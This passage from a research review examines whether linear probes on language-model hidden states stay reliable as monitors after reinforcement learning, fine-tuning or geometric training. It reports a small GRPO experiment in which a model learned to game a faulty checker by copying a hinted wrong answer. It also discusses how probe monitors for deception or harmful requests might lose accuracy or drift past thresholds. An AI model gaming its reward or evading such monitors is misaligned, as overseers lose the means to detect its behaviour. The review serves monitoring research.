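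Yeung and Ramaswamy also report that optimization made the probe's direction causal. Adding this direction to the hidden states gave an accuracy 8.3 points higher than adding a random one. In the model trained only with the checker, the same comparison gave differences between −7.2 and +2.1 points, which they treat as noise. The 8.3-point difference is only slightly larger than the largest of these, so it is weak evidence that the direction is causal.

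### Probes after ordinary reinforcement learning

*Probing the Origins of Reasoning Performance* (Rahman, Gurugubelli and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with models trained by supervised fine-tuning on math problems. Linear probes on the reinforcement learning models tended to predict more accurately whether an answer was correct. Replacing a layer's output with its average did more damage in the deeper layers of the reinforcement learning models, while all layers mattered about equally in the supervised models. Rahman and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning fundamentally restructures how a model represents problems.

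Comparing finished models cannot isolate the effect of the training method if their data or starting points differ. A probe's accuracy also depends on how often the model is right. A probe that always predicts "correct" is 80% accurate on a model that solves 80% of the problems, but only 60% accurate on one that solves 60%. Balancing the classes or using AUROC avoids this problem, as in the Countdown experiment.

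In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models of the Qwen2.5-7B series to see whether probes could find the answer in the hidden states before the model had written anything. Even the best post-trained model improved on the base model's probe accuracy by less than 5 points on 13 of 16 tasks, although the accuracy of its written answers rose by as much as 54 points. In this test, the distilled models did better than the one trained purely by reinforcement learning. These results need not contradict Rahman and colleagues, because training can make it easier to predict whether a finished answer is correct without making the answer easier to find before the model starts writing.

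*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) retrained probes at successive stages of training. Their accuracy in decoding information given in the prompt rose from 0.787 in the base OLMo-2-7B to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, then stayed level through DPO and RLVR. In Tülu 3.1, which went through the same three stages, effective rank rose during DPO and fell during RLVR. If OLMo-2's rank changed the same way during those two stages, its probe accuracy did not change with it. In a separate GRPO run on code, the model's recall of information from the prompt fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps, with no detectable trend in probe accuracy.

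Retraining a probe does not always restore its performance. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for information about a text, such as its authorship, before and after post-training. The performance of probes on the text's own tokens changed little. But at the last position before the answer, probes fitted separately to each version of the model did worse after post-training in four of six model families on at least one set of texts. A test at only one position could miss such a loss.

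Some reinforcement learning runs change the hidden states too little to test a probe. Tsatsos excluded the available reinforcement learning checkpoints because their hidden states had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models. Distillation and instruction tuning changed the hidden states more, but the AUROC of frozen probes for harmful requests changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set.

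### When the text is enough

A probe can remain accurate without improving on a direct check of the output. In a small GRPO experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a faulty checker for arithmetic problems accepted a particular wrong number, which also appeared in the prompt as a hint. Within about five training steps, the model was copying that number every time. A linear probe detected the copying with an AUROC of 0.998, but comparing the answer with the hint was correct in every case. Before the model began its answer, when a warning would have been more useful, the probe's AUROC was 0.565, close to chance.

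The experiment could not test a better disguised hack. When the checker also required several lines of working, the model solved the problems honestly instead of inventing steps that led to the wrong number. GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that the model sometimes produces, and this model never produced the disguised hack. Probes might still help with hacks that leave no trace in the text, but this experiment, which used one small model and artificial problems, gives no evidence about those.

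Probes add more in some other settings. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) predicted whether Qwen3 models would solve hard mathematics problems. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77–0.78 for a classifier that used eleven text features. Tsatsos found a larger advantage, 0.15–0.20, on prompts whose harmless versions deliberately contain alarming words. On other prompts, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20.

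Probe tests after geometric training need a text-only classifier for comparison, because the training can change what the model writes, as SR-GRPO does. If the new wording made some property more obvious, a probe's AUROC could rise even if the hidden states had lost other information about that property.

### The comparison still missing

*Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* is the closest study to a test of geometry and probes together, and it examined models before and after ordinary RLVR. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe for news topics to a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, then applied it unchanged to a version that had undergone prolonged RLVR. The probe transferred better than a similar one did between a base model and a version of it after supervised training. The lists of each token's five nearest neighbours also overlapped more after RLVR, with an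 average score of 0.455, compared with 0.052 after supervised training.

Linear CKA stayed high, so Chan and colleagues conclude that RLVR preserves the global geometry. This measure compares the inner products between all pairs of hidden states after subtracting their mean. It equals 1 if two representations differ only by a rotation and a uniform change of scale, but it can stay close to 1 even when the rank changes greatly. For example, removing all fifty small directions from spectrum A, introduced earlier, reduces its effective rank from 14.1 to 1 but leaves linear CKA at 0.99, even though a probe that depended on one of those directions would fail.

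A loss term for effective rank would also exert a different kind of pressure from the probe penalties. A linear probe's score changes only when a hidden state moves along the probe's weights. For the entropy $S_1$ whose exponential is the effective rank, the derivative with respect to each eigenvalue is

$$\frac{\partial S_1}{\partial\lambda_i}=-\frac{\ln p_i+S_1}{\sum_j\lambda_j}.$$

The derivative is positive for directions whose share of the variance is below $1/\operatorname{erank}$ and negative for those above it. In spectrum A, this threshold is about 7%, so the term would enlarge all fifty small directions and shrink the large one. Held-out toxicity probes could still work after training with a penalty on one direction, but fail after training that puts pressure on the whole spectrum. If the reward enters as a scalar, this pressure is only indirect.

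The probe experiments also mostly tested the property that training had targeted. A rank reward doesn't target a property of this kind, so the relevant probes would be for unrelated properties, such as deception or harmful requests. Chan and colleagues did probe for an unrelated property, but they didn't train with a geometric reward. Most of the results are AUROCs, which can stay high even if all of a monitor's scores have moved past its threshold.

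A direct test would be to train two copies of one model with the same correctness reward and add the geometric term to only one of them. Running both copies on the same stored texts would separate changes in the hidden states from changes in what the models write. Comparing frozen probes, frozen probes with new thresholds and retrained probes would then show whether any drop in probe performance came from the probe's old weights, its old threshold or information missing from the hidden states.
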